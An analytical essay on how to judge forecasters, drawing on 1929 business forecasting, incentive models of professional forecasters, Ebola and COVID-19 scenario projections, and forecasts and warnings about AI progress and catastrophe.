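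Institutions can give forecasters information that nobody else has, such as the internal data that Anthropic showed METR, but a whole institution can also be wrong. In September 1900, Isaac Cline, the Weather Bureau's man in Galveston, could not conceive that an approaching hurricane would take the path it did. Some leading Cuban forecasters correctly said that it would hit the Texas coast, as Econlib recounts from Erik Larson's book *Isaac's Storm*. It was the deadliest hurricane in American history, and anyone who had listened only to official forecasters would have missed the warning. Listening only to official forecasters on AI would exclude Dominus, the pseudonymous analyst who found the drift in ForecastBench's scale.

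Open scoring would have been the fairest test for Elmer. The Bureau could have asked him and its own forecasters to predict the weather in St. Paul for the same days, then used the scores to decide whether he belonged on the list. Hicks could have entered too, but only if he named a place and a day. Even a fair test with a pass mark misclassifies some people, though. Suppose 100 people take a test of 40 independent yes-or-no questions. Twenty of them have real skill and a 65% chance of getting each question right, while the other 80 guess at random.

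| Pass mark | Skilled entrants who pass | Skilled entrants who fail | Coin-tossers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 right out of 40 | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| 28 right out of 40 | 6 | 14 | 1 |

At the lower pass mark, about four in ten of those who pass have no skill. Raising the mark excludes nearly all the unskilled forecasters, but it also fails more than two-thirds of the skilled ones. Only a longer test reduces both kinds of mistake, but the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent questions would.

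For this reason it is better to publish everyone's record than to set a pass mark, so that readers can choose how strict to be. A newspaper looking for a range of opinion can quote a few unskilled forecasters without much harm, while a company that will act on a single forecast should demand a much longer record. Open scoring should be the first test for any forecast that resolves within a year or so. Where the important evidence is private, as with the pace of research inside a company, readers need an evaluator with access to it, and should prefer one that says what it was not allowed to publish. The four rules don't help much with forecasts for dates decades away, so readers have to examine the argument.

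### Weak or dishonest

Weak and dishonest forecasters may produce equally bad forecasts. It is usually impossible to know what forecasters privately believe, but there is evidence of how they acted. Seal remarks that Pietruska declines to judge whether the prophets she studies believed the predictions they sold, and Hicks may have been sincere about Vulcan.

The most useful check on a claimed success rate is the complete list of forecasts behind it. Weak but honest forecasters will provide a list that makes them look bad, perhaps without realising it, while dishonest ones will offer a percentage, a few famous successes, or a list with some misses removed. Comparing the list with a saved copy of the original forecasts will show whether anyone has changed the wording or moved a date.

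A difference between what forecasters tell customers and what they tell colleagues is a worse sign than any number of misses. Elmer admitted that he had sometimes issued long-range forecasts he knew were partly guesswork. That was dishonest, even if he deserved credit for admitting it, and Abbe's verdict of "honest" was too generous to those forecasts. The modern equivalent would be an executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away while making private plans that assume twenty. It also counts against forecasters if they become more confident without new evidence when an editor or client wants something dramatic.

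How forecasters respond to a mistake can also help show whether they are acting in good faith. When the AI Futures Project wrote that its own method had "huge weaknesses", it gave readers reason to doubt its dates but to trust its good faith. Forecasters who don't know their method is weak will usually argue about the evidence, while those who know are more likely to attack the critic or claim they meant something else.

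Cautious language is a poor guide to honesty. In the early twentieth century, American courts came to tolerate fortune-tellers who claimed only to say what the cards or the stars "indicated" and let customers decide whether to believe them. The famous fortune-teller Evangeline Adams kept a thriving business this way despite repeated attempts to shut it down. A forecaster who says that AI "could" transform the economy "within years" is protected in the same way. They may be sincere, but the wording is too vague for anyone to check whether they are right. A critic can offer to help turn the claim into a probability with a date. Accepting is a good sign, but refusing proves little because well-known people have a lot to lose from being graded.

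For a forecaster who is weak but honest, it is enough to publish the score next to the baseline. An accusation of dishonesty should name the particular act, such as a deleted forecast or an invented success rate, and the accuser should let the forecaster respond before printing it. If the Bureau had written to Elmer before July 1904, it might have learned what Abbe later had to acknowledge. Abbe did at least print his apology in the journal that had carried the list, with Elmer's reply beneath it.

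## When forecasters are paid for their forecasts

The Weather Bureau's forecasters drew a government salary whatever they predicted. Business forecasters in the 1920s made their living from subscriptions, and most people who forecast AI for a living depend on an employer, donor, investor or audience that cares what they say. Such interests can distort a forecast or make readers distrust a sound one. The forecasts of 1929 help distinguish these two effects, because the forecasters' letters survive and economists have since reanalyzed their data.

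### Harvard's three curves

The Harvard Economic Service began selling forecasts to business executives in 1919. A subscription cost $100 a year, according to *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986). *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting* (Friedman, 2009) recounts that the service added a weekly letter in 1922 and that its director, Charles Bullock, made agreements with John Maynard Keynes and other Europeans. *Celebrated, Criticized, and Copied Around the World* (Sambor, 2016) reports that the number of subscribers rose from 740 in 1921 to 2,395 in 1924. At the full price, those 2,395 subscribers would have paid about $240,000 a year.

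The statistician Warren Persons built the forecasts on three curves. Curve A represented speculation and combined share prices with New York bank clearings. Curve B represented business and came to combine commodity prices with bank payments outside New York. Curve C represented money and tracked the interest rates on companies' short-term loans. Persons removed the seasonal pattern from each series, measured how far it was from its long-run trend, and rescaled the result so that all three curves fitted on one chart.

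The main rule was that B would turn down six to twelve months after A did. The rule for C was less clear. Interest rates were low between a recession and the next boom, so the same low point could mark the end of one cycle or the start of another.

On the chart for 1904 to 1913, the curves followed one another closely. A 1923 advertisement called this an "eleven-year test" and claimed that the service had "anticipated every important business change, by from six to ten months". But Persons had searched those same years for series that moved in this order, so the close fit showed only that he had found them. The M competitions later avoided this problem by testing each method on data that its user had not seen. Harvard could claim one success on newer data, as it advertised that subscribers had received six months' warning of the depression of 1920.

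Irving Fisher of Yale started from the theory that when prices are rising, money and credit are growing faster than the supply of goods. Borrowers then repay their loans in dollars that buy less, so borrowing is cheaper in real terms and businesses produce more. Falling prices have the opposite effect. From 1923 Fisher published a weekly index of commodity prices in a newspaper column, and in 1925 he added an index of the fifty best-selling shares. In 1926 his associate Karl Karsten argued that Harvard's curves did not lag one another as the service supposed.

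Fisher had started the column to teach the public that the dollar's value changes. By February 1929 he was advertising a "trustworthy barometer of commerce" to investors, and the next year he began selling a more detailed service.

### What the two services forecast

The table covers both services through the crash and the Depression and is based on the letters and columns that Fair and colleagues collected. The last column gives American industrial production, with June 1929 set at 100.

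| Date | Harvard | Fisher | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1929 | Expects "some recession", with signs that "continue to pile up" | | 98–99 |
| September 1929 | Sees no sharp decline, and business still active | Calls alarm over share prices unjustified | 99 |
| October 1929 | Expects the Federal Reserve to step in if a recession becomes serious | Thinks a severe business slump unlikely | 98 |
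| November 1929 | Says the recession is "not the precursor of business depression" | Says shares have good reason to recover | 93 |
| December 1929 | Forecasts recovery in the spring | Says the panic has not ended the era of high share prices | 89 |
| May 1930 | | Compares the recession to a thunder-shower and that of 1920–21 to a tornado | 85 |
| August 1930 | Says recovery will not be "long delayed" | | 77 |
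| June 1931 | Says improvement is "already under way" | | 70 |
| October 1931 | | Thinks September may have been the lowest point | 60 |
| December 1931 | Finds no adequate grounds for forecasting a revival | | 59 |

The most famous forecast came from Fisher, who said on 15 October 1929 that shares had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The crash began nine days later, as Price recounts in *The Past of Forecasting*. Production reached its lowest point, 47, in July 1932.

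Harvard's spring warnings were mild, but they make its later confidence harder to explain. The economist James Tobin passed on a story about that summer, which he heard as a graduate student from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor who worked on the service. A statistical assistant was alarmed because the charts seemed to show an imminent sharp downturn. Crum saw nothing in current business conditions to justify the alarm. He also feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could itself harm the markets and the economy, so he kept it out of the published letter.

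### The retest

Fair and colleagues asked what a modern statistician would have forecast from the same data. Using only the months before each forecast, they estimated equations for how each series had usually moved with its own past values and with the other series, then ran them forward for two years. One version used the delays of six to twelve months that Harvard's analysts believed in, and another estimated the relationship between the curves from the data. A third used Fisher's price indices. The table shows the rise or fall in industrial production that each version forecast.

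| Version | Forecast from June 1929 to June 1931 | Forecast from September 1929 to September 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's curves, with Harvard's delays | −2% | −7% |
| Harvard's curves, without those delays | −15% | +18% |
| Fisher's indices | +22% | +24% |
| What happened | −30% | −37% |

Only one of the six forecasts, of a 15% fall, gives the assistant much support. It came from a drop of about a tenth in curve A between March and June 1929. Neither Fisher's share index nor the one Alfred Cowles compiled later shows that drop, so it may have been a quirk of Harvard's data. By October curve A had recovered, and the same equations produced a forecast of a boom.

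The equations stayed too optimistic after the crash because in the 1920s a shock had usually moved production to a new level, where it stayed or resumed its growth. Each new forecast therefore started from a lower point and then levelled off or rose, while actual production kept falling. Using data up to August 1930, when production stood at 77, the version with Harvard's delays forecast 84 for two years later, but the actual figure was 48. The data contained one sharp downturn, in 1920–21, which had ended quickly, and both services kept comparing the new slump with it.

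Fair and colleagues conclude that Harvard and Yale "tied", because the evidence justified both services' view, even though it turned out to be wrong. They also think Crum may have been right to overrule the assistant. But their results don't justify the services' confidence. The same three curves implied a 15% fall in July and an 18% rise in October, so they were a poor basis for any firm forecast. Yet after the crash, Harvard told subscribers in its letter that a serious and prolonged depression was "out of the question".

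### Greed or honest error

Historians have often been less forgiving. According to Sambor, John Kenneth Galbraith and Charles Kindleberger linked the hardship after 1929 to forecasters' greed and overreach. Galbraith wrote that Harvard's professors afterwards "again donned their accustomed garb of humility". The Harvard economist Edward Mason doubted that a university should both do serious research and sell short-term forecasts to business.

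The advertisements support these critics, since they presented a fit to old data as a test, but the forecasts support the critics less. The service warned of recession in April and May 1929, when its readers were making money, which a service that sold only reassurance would not have done. According to a second-hand account, Crum said he kept silent out of fear for the markets, not fear of losing subscribers. Fisher seems to have believed his own forecasts, because the crash and the Depression ruined him financially, according to strategy+business.

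Sambor fairly objects that judging the forecasters by a single catastrophe shows them only at their worst. The retest also suggests that forecasters with the same data but no financial stake would have missed the Depression. Money probably affected the tone of the forecasts more than their direction, since an honest letter in November 1929 would have said "We don't know how bad this will get," and that would have been hard to sell for $100 a year.

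### When it pays to stand out

Some customers follow a forecaster closely and notice every error, while others look only at who did best last year. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who want to please both kinds. In the model, an employer cuts a forecaster's pay for large errors but adds a bonus for publicity. Only forecasters who get the number exactly right earn publicity, and they share it.

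Suppose ten forecasters agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. Those who forecast correctly share publicity worth $100,000, and for now nothing else affects their pay. If all ten say 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting $10,000, for an expected $5,000. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000, for an expected $20,000. Forecasters will therefore keep switching until five say 2%, three say 1% and two say 3%, when each can expect $10,000. They will seem to disagree, although all ten believe the same thing. If accuracy also affects pay, the forecasts cluster more tightly around the middle.

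Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 20 years of growth forecasts in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Those at industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37. The average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of 37 of the 38 firms with long records, and no firm beat it in both halves of the period.

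Reputation can instead pull forecasts toward the consensus. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) consider clients who want to know how good a forecaster's private information is. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and one economist's own research points to 6%. If she trusts both equally, her best guess is 4%. Clients who assume she is honest can infer the 6% from her forecast of 4%, and they will judge her research by how close 6% comes to the outcome. Because she expects the outcome to be about 4%, she would look better if they thought her research had pointed to 4%. To give that impression, she has to publish 3%.

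A forecaster who wants to look well informed may keep her forecast close to the consensus, and sensible clients will learn to expect this. They can then learn from her forecast whether her research pointed up or down, but little about how far, so she becomes less useful to them. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that forecasters in a contest with one winner do the opposite and exaggerate whatever sets them apart.

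To see which effect is stronger, economists estimate the weight *w* that forecasters give to their private information:

published forecast = *w* × private information + (1 − *w*) × shared expectation

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, did this with *Business Week*'s growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that honest forecasters would have used a weight of 0.13 and that the actual forecasters used 0.27. In the example above, that would move the published forecast from 2.5% to 3.1%. This gap suggests that the forecasters were exaggerating their differences, though overconfidence in their own research would produce the same pattern.

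A comparison with the Federal Reserve makes overconfidence a less likely explanation. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) found that professional forecasters gave too little weight to information that everyone had, such as the previous survey's average, and too much to their private information. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it publishes after five years, showed no such bias. Its staff may be better forecasters, but they also had no audience to impress.

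Age may matter too. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters in the *Business Week* survey became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports contrary results from a survey that does not publish forecasters' names, and attributes the conflict to the surveys' different methods.

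When forecasters scatter their forecasts to win attention, their exaggerations mostly cancel in the average. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that this scattering makes the average 30 to 100% more precise than an average of the forecasters' real beliefs would be. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the forecasters share.

Forecasters can also share a bias without being paid for it. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) quotes a study by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, who linked *Wall Street Journal* forecasters to their political parties. Republicans forecast 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democrats when a Republican was president, and the Republicans' forecasts were less accurate in those years.

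### Who gains from AI forecasts

Company leaders gain when investors, customers and recruits expect rapid progress. Since Todd found their recent forecasts only slightly too optimistic, this interest may affect what they choose to forecast more than how optimistic their forecasts are. For example, a chief executive has more to gain from predicting when a breakthrough will happen than from predicting when an accident will.

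The same company can also gain from a modest forecast. Anthropic's rules call for stronger safeguards once AI speeds up its research enough, so a low estimate of the speed-up delays them. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast its AI research was accelerating. A wish to impress investors would have led to a higher estimate. The low one could have come from a wish to avoid stronger safeguards, or from ordinary caution while the pace was changing quickly. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

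METR has an interest of its own, since it needs companies to keep giving it access. Stock analysts have a similar interest, and Marinovic and colleagues review research that links analysts' excessive optimism partly to their need for inside information from the companies they cover. METR did publish an unwelcome finding and a list of what it could not discuss, which is some evidence that it has kept its independence.

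Safety groups gain attention and donations when danger seems close, and most of their staff joined because they already thought it was. A reader may reasonably wonder whether the AI Futures Project's wish for a pause affected the earlier dates it published in November 2026. It is somewhat reassuring that the group moved its dates later during 2025, even though this weakened its case. A group deserves more suspicion if its forecasts only ever move in the direction that suits its campaign.

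Grant-funded forecasters have to satisfy the people who review their next application. If those reviewers respect the prevailing view, a researcher has a reason to stay close to it, like the economist who published 3%. Such caution would make median forecasts move earlier year after year, but so would slowness to learn. Funders can also influence forecasts through the questions they pay for. A foundation that worries about catastrophe will pay for more questions about catastrophe than about hospital waiting times, even if it never tries to influence the answers.

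Investors gain when others come to share their view after they have bought. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, for example, would profit if more people believed his essay. A forecaster with money at stake is probably sincere but can still be wrong, as Fisher was.

People who compare human and AI forecasters can have interests too, as Good Judgment and de Neufville do.

Journalists add to the reward for standing out. Laster and colleagues describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after a desk file of telephone numbers, in which a reporter who needs a gloomy quotation calls someone who is always gloomy, whether or not that person has ever been right. Someone who always expects AI to destroy humanity, or always calls it a bubble, can get many interviews. A forecaster who gives a probability of 20% and explains why is less likely to be called.

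### Disclosures and separations

None of these interests shows that a particular forecast is wrong. The measures below would help readers judge how much an interest has affected a forecast, or would weaken the interest, but each has a drawback.

| Measure | How it would help | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters list their employer, funders, clients and relevant investments beside each forecast | Readers can see who gains if they believe it | Readers may dismiss an accurate forecast because of who paid for it |
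| A company gives investors, regulators and safety reviewers the same forecast | It can't sound bold to one audience and modest to another | Rivals learn more, and lawyers may insist on vaguer wording |
| An outside evaluator sees internal evidence, may publish its disagreements, and gets its money elsewhere | Someone without shares in the company checks the estimate | Leaks become more likely, and the company can still refuse access next time |
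| Funders commit money for several years and see the results only on publication | An unwelcome number can't end the grant | Funders are slower to drop a poor forecaster |
| One team makes the forecast and another campaigns on it | The wish to persuade has less influence on the number | Small groups lack the staff, and the campaigners may understand the forecast less well |
| An organisation files the internal forecasts that managers overrule and releases them after a fixed delay | An alarm like the Harvard assistant's leaves a record | The record comes too late to act on, and staff may stop writing alarms down |
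| A survey publishes forecasts without names | Forecasters gain less by standing out or by conforming | Nobody earns credit or blame, and many economists just submit the number they have already published |

The first measure is the easiest, and a forecaster can adopt it alone. The second would do the most to reduce the problem in the Anthropic case, where investors and safety reviewers have reasons to hope for different answers.

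Separations also have to be public. Harvard made the Economic Service formally independent in 1928 because it worried about mixing academic and business interests. It did not announce the change until 1931, when a graduate complained in the alumni magazine that Harvard should give up prophecy and "stick to education". Subscribers who trusted the 1929 letters because of Harvard's name did not know about the separation.

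## Judging warnings that change the outcome

In the summer of 1929 a Harvard professor reportedly kept an alarming forecast out of the Economic Service's letter because he feared that publishing it would harm the markets. A warning can also lead people to prevent the harm it predicts, which may make the forecaster look wrong. But forecasters who were wrong can also claim that their warnings prevented the harm. If the public accepts that explanation for every miss, no warning can be proved wrong, and people can't tell a careful forecaster from an alarmist.

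Weather warnings are mostly easy to judge because they don't change the weather. Robert FitzRoy's storm warnings could keep a ship in harbour, but anyone could still check whether the storm came. Epidemic warnings are harder to judge because people who respond by isolating the sick change the epidemic. AI warnings are also harder to judge, because a government that responds by halting AI development changes when AI reaches a given ability.

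### Ebola in West Africa

By the end of August 2014 the World Health Organization had counted 2,914 cases of Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In September, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected that if nothing changed, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. It also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by that date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in safer care at home by late December.

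The model, a spreadsheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed that a patient at home without isolation infected 1.8 other people on average. A patient in a treatment unit infected 0.12, and one in safer home care, with a safe burial if they died, infected 0.18. In late August about 10% of patients were in units and 8% in safer home care, so the average patient infected:

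(0.10 × 0.12) + (0.08 × 0.18) + (0.82 × 1.8) = 1.50

Any figure above 1 means the epidemic grows. With 25% in units and 45% in safer home care, the average is:

(0.25 × 0.12) + (0.45 × 0.18) + (0.30 × 1.8) = 0.65

On these assumptions, the epidemic starts to shrink once about half of patients are in either kind of care.

Foreign governments then sent money and staff. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, the CDC's own review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015. It estimates that in Liberia, from late September to the end of October, about 20% of patients were in treatment units and 35% in safer community care. The combined 55% was just past the model's tipping point, and transmission fell rapidly in the following months.

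The blog emptywheel (2015) put the actual count at about 21,000 cases on 11 January 2015, and the epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases. Both totals include Guinea, which the projection left out, so the worst case was more than 25 times too high.

That doesn't show whether the model was right or wrong, because the worst case assumed that nobody would respond. Emptywheel called the projection with isolation "a remarkable achievement", but compared a regional count with a chart that the CDC had captioned as covering only Liberia. The CDC estimated that isolation had prevented 9,097 cases in those weeks, but that figure came from its own modelling, so it isn't an independent test.

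A fairer test uses the weeks before the response could have had much effect. In the second week of September, the model was about 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone, which is good for a forecast made about two weeks ahead. The January figure was for almost five months ahead, and small errors in the growth rate matter much more over that period. The model projected 8,000 cases by 30 September. From there, doubling every 20 days would give about 390,000 cases by 20 January, while doubling every 30 days would give about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues suggested it might be better to limit such projections to about three months. They also wrote that the highest figures would become "very unlikely" as help arrived.

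The CDC credits its projection with helping to prompt the response, along with "other factors" such as a United Nations assessment of needs. How much a projection influenced the response doesn't show whether it was sound.

### Report 9

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections for COVID-19 in Britain and the United States in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The table shows the British figures.

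| Conditions | Projected deaths in Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: for about three months, the sick isolate, their households quarantine and people over 70 keep their distance | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: the whole population keeps its distance whenever intensive care fills up, for two years, alongside other measures | 5,600 to 120,000 |

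The suppression range is wide because the team varied the measures, the number of intensive-care cases that would trigger them, and how contagious they assumed the virus was.

Newspapers mostly repeated the first figure, usually as half a million. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* says that the *Daily Telegraph* reported deaths on this scale the next day and described the data as "terrifying". Ferguson and colleagues had called the absence of any response "unlikely", but only in brackets, and they wrote that in an uncontrolled epidemic "we would predict" 510,000 deaths. This wording partly explains why a reader might have taken the figure for a forecast.

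Nine days later Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay at 20,000 or below now that Britain had locked down. Critics said he had slashed his prediction. In a statement that Truth or Fiction (2020) reprinted, he replied that the new figure assumed the lockdown and that his estimate without it was unchanged. The Washington Examiner's *‘Confusion’* (2020) reported his correction. The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checking service, later rated as false a graphic that listed half a million deaths among his failed predictions.

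Newspapers also gave Report 9 most of the credit for the lockdown. Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues (2022), in *Domesticating models*, studied 111 articles published in British papers between January and March 2020. Almost all the coverage of the change in policy attributed it to the Imperial team, and only the *Guardian* mentioned similar work at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. But the government's modelling committee had been reconsidering the existing plan since 10 March, when the epidemiologist Steven Riley circulated a paper arguing that it would overwhelm intensive care. Riley also expected frightened people to cut their contacts whatever the government did. If he was right, subtracting the actual death toll from 510,000 overstates how many lives the lockdown saved, because fewer than 510,000 people would have died without it.

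Nobody can check the 510,000 directly, but the suppression figures are easier to judge, and they were too low. The United Kingdom's official death toll passed 20,000 in April 2020 and 120,000 in February 2021, less than halfway through the two years that the projections covered. The projections missed partly because ministers did not switch restrictions on and off at the points the scenarios assumed. Errors in the model also contributed. It used reproduction numbers (how many people each case infects at the start) from 2.0 to 2.6, but Ferguson soon put the figure at just over 3, and the virus had begun spreading in Britain earlier than the model assumed.

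A modeller can fairly make a forecast conditional on what the government does, but still has to answer for assumptions that don't depend on policy, such as how contagious the virus is and that 0.9% of infected people would die. Antibody surveys, which show how many people have had the virus, can test the assumed death rate with or without a lockdown.

The report projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States without any response. Two years later, an Econlib blogger wrote that Ferguson had been "basically correct", since more than 900,000 Americans had died despite precautions and vaccines. That toll makes the projection more believable and is strong evidence that the virus wasn't mild, but it doesn't confirm the 2.2 million figure, because it would fit a projection of 1.5 million just as well.

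### Splitting the error

A test of a scenario projection has to separate two errors: how far events departed from the scenario's conditions, and how far the model would have been wrong even if the conditions had held. Take the projection that 900 people a week will need hospital beds by February if schools stay open. Suppose the city closes its schools, and only 500 people a week need beds. The modeller then reruns the saved model with the schools closed and changes nothing else, and it gives 600. The miss of 400 splits like this:

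(900 − 600) + (600 − 500) = 300 + 100

The school closures account for 300 of the miss, and model error accounts for the other 100. The rerun is reliable only if someone archived the model beforehand, because otherwise a modeller could adjust it afterwards to hide that error.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to one of the largest collections of scenario projections. The hub, a companion to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths three months to a year ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, combining high and low settings for each of two uncertain factors, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how contagious a new variant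 would be.

The evaluators did not rerun the models, though they suggest it as a better test. They took a cheaper route:

1. They checked whether reality had fallen between the high and low settings. It had for 14 of the 19 factors they could check.
2. They dropped the rest of a round once a variant that its scenarios had not anticipated caused at least half of the country's infections. This removed 79 of 400 weeks.
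3. For the remaining weeks they kept only the one or two scenarios closest to what had happened.
4. They scored those projections as if they were forecasts.

In the weeks when its conditions roughly held, the ensemble of all the teams' models did 46% better than a "no change" baseline on cases, 39% better on hospital admissions and 58% better on deaths. It was still overconfident, because its 95% ranges contained the outcome only about 79% of the time. The typical single model's ranges contained it only about 40% of the time. The ensemble also identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when a warning is most useful.

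The scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them outdated. In half the published rounds, this happened before the projection period ended. The hub scrapped another round before release because Omicron had arrived.

Separating errors in a scenario's settings from errors in the models is most useful for finding out why a projection missed. In two rounds in 2021, the teams had a realistic range for how contagious the Delta variant was, but the ensemble still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, so the scenario's settings couldn't explain the miss. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than the teams expected and that people changed their behaviour. For the first Omicron wave, the settings were right and the projections were very good. The method also showed that some projections were right for the wrong reasons. The scenarios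 closest to what happened should have given the most accurate projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons.

The people who ran the hub and its models also evaluated the projections, and they chose the closest scenarios after seeing the results. They acknowledge that this gives scenario projections an advantage over forecasts, which get only one try. Counting an unexpected variant as a failure of the scenario rather than the model is fair to the models, but a hospital manager who had planned around the projection would still have had the wrong number of beds. A scorecard should therefore show both how well the models did and how long their scenarios remained realistic.

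### A warning about AI

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the group also called for one. If governments agree to slow down and no such AI appears, the group can say its advice worked, though some observations would still count against its forecast.

A collapse in investment would not excuse a miss under this wording because it would not be deliberate. The forecast also relies on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and a slowdown in 2027 can't change the pace in 2026.

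| What people observe | What it means for the forecast |
|---|---|
| No slowdown, and no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 | Counts against it |
| The whole industry pauses from early 2027, and no such AI arrives | No evidence either way about the date |
| Anthropic releases the evidence it withheld, which shows that progress had barely sped up by October 2026 | Counts against it, pause or no pause |
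| Progress falls far behind the forecast in the months before a pause begins | Counts against it |
| Some companies pause, and progress stalls just as much at those that don't | Counts against it |
| A company pauses for two weeks, and the AI arrives a year late | Counts against it, because the delay is far longer than the pause |

The last row needs a rule, which the group could write now. For example, the rule could extend the deadline by the length of any pause plus three months for restarting work, so that a short pause could not excuse a miss of several years. The group should also define "substantial". Otherwise it could decide after the fact whether a modest safety measure was enough to void the forecast.

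These observations test the forecast of what AI will be able to do, much as a sailor can check whether the storm came. Whether such an AI would cause a catastrophe is a harder question, because there are no past cases to check it against. For any harm, though, a forecaster can publish the probability with precautions, the probability without them, and the chance that people take them. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 40% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown is as likely as not. The overall forecast is:

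(0.5 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.25

Headlines will probably feature the 40%, as they did the half million. But a forecaster who has published all three numbers can't later choose which one they meant. If the slowdown happens, both the 10% forecast and the 50% chance given to a slowdown can be scored.

### Crying wolf

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. Some Victorian doctors did believe that rail travel drove passengers mad, but that is a much smaller fear than extinction. Past scares are a reason to start out sceptical of alarm about any new technology, but they don't show whether a particular warning is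 sound.

Roose's charge is easier to check, because it concerns what advocates actually claimed.

| Warning | Claim and condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on its language model GPT-2, 2019 | People might misuse the full model if the company released it at once | OpenAI released it in stages that year, and no disaster followed |
| Open letter calling for a six-month pause, March 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 could pose serious risks; no date or probability | Companies did not pause, and nobody can score the letter |
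| Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*, March 2023 | If anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone will most likely die; no date | The condition has not clearly occurred |
| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority; no date or probability | Nobody can score it |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Falls due between 2028 and 2043 |

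Only Hinton's claim is an unconditional forecast with a date, and it is not yet due. Yudkowsky's is conditional, and the GPT-2 warning was a precaution against something that might happen. The two public statements of 2023 were appeals for action. Defenders usually reply that critics rarely name a dated prediction of catastrophe that has failed, and this is true of these prominent examples. *AI 2027* did include dated predictions, and both its authors and outsiders have graded them.

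This reply shows that the advocates don't have a long list of failed forecasts, but it doesn't show that they forecast well, since most of these warnings gave no date to check them against. Yudkowsky's condition also needs a definition of superhuman intelligence. AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, and a critic could fairly ask how much more it must do to meet the condition.

Another defense of AI warnings that haven't come true is that precautions prevented the harm. That may be true of some misuse, since companies test their models and block dangerous requests. The signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause can't make this argument, because companies went on to train more powerful models without pausing. If the signatories had put a high probability on disaster within two years, they would have been wrong.

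Years without a catastrophe count more heavily against advocates who thought one was likely. Suppose ten major models have come out and each had the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance was 50%, the probability of ten quiet releases was about 1 in 1,000. At 10% it was about 35%, and at 5% about 60%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that each new model would probably cause a catastrophe, but weak evidence against someone who put the risk at 5% and thought that too high to accept, because they also expected most releases to pass quietly.

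A false alarm can do harm even when the warning gave the danger a low probability. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules, including outside audits, for models above a certain amount of training computation. Publicly available models had already passed that level, and they did not cause a catastrophe. Although the proposal was not a forecast, it would have imposed real costs to guard against a danger that those models turned out not to pose. Advocates who propose a threshold could state how likely they think serious harm is just above it. Once companies had released models above it without the rules, anyone could check whether the threshold was too low.

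## Forecasting harms that have never happened

Nobody can score a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 in time to use the result. Survival could be confirmed only in 2100, long after the decisions that relied on the forecast, and extinction would leave nobody to score it. A single outcome would also reveal little about whether a small probability was accurate. Forecasters who said 3% and 0.003% would both have expected survival, and if it happened, their Brier scores would differ by less than 0.001.

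Success on questions that resolve sooner may not show that someone can forecast rare catastrophes. Superforecasters earned their title in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, which used events that the question writers thought 10 to 90% likely, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They say nobody has tested whether the same selection and training produce good judges of rare catastrophes, and they expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events get rarer.

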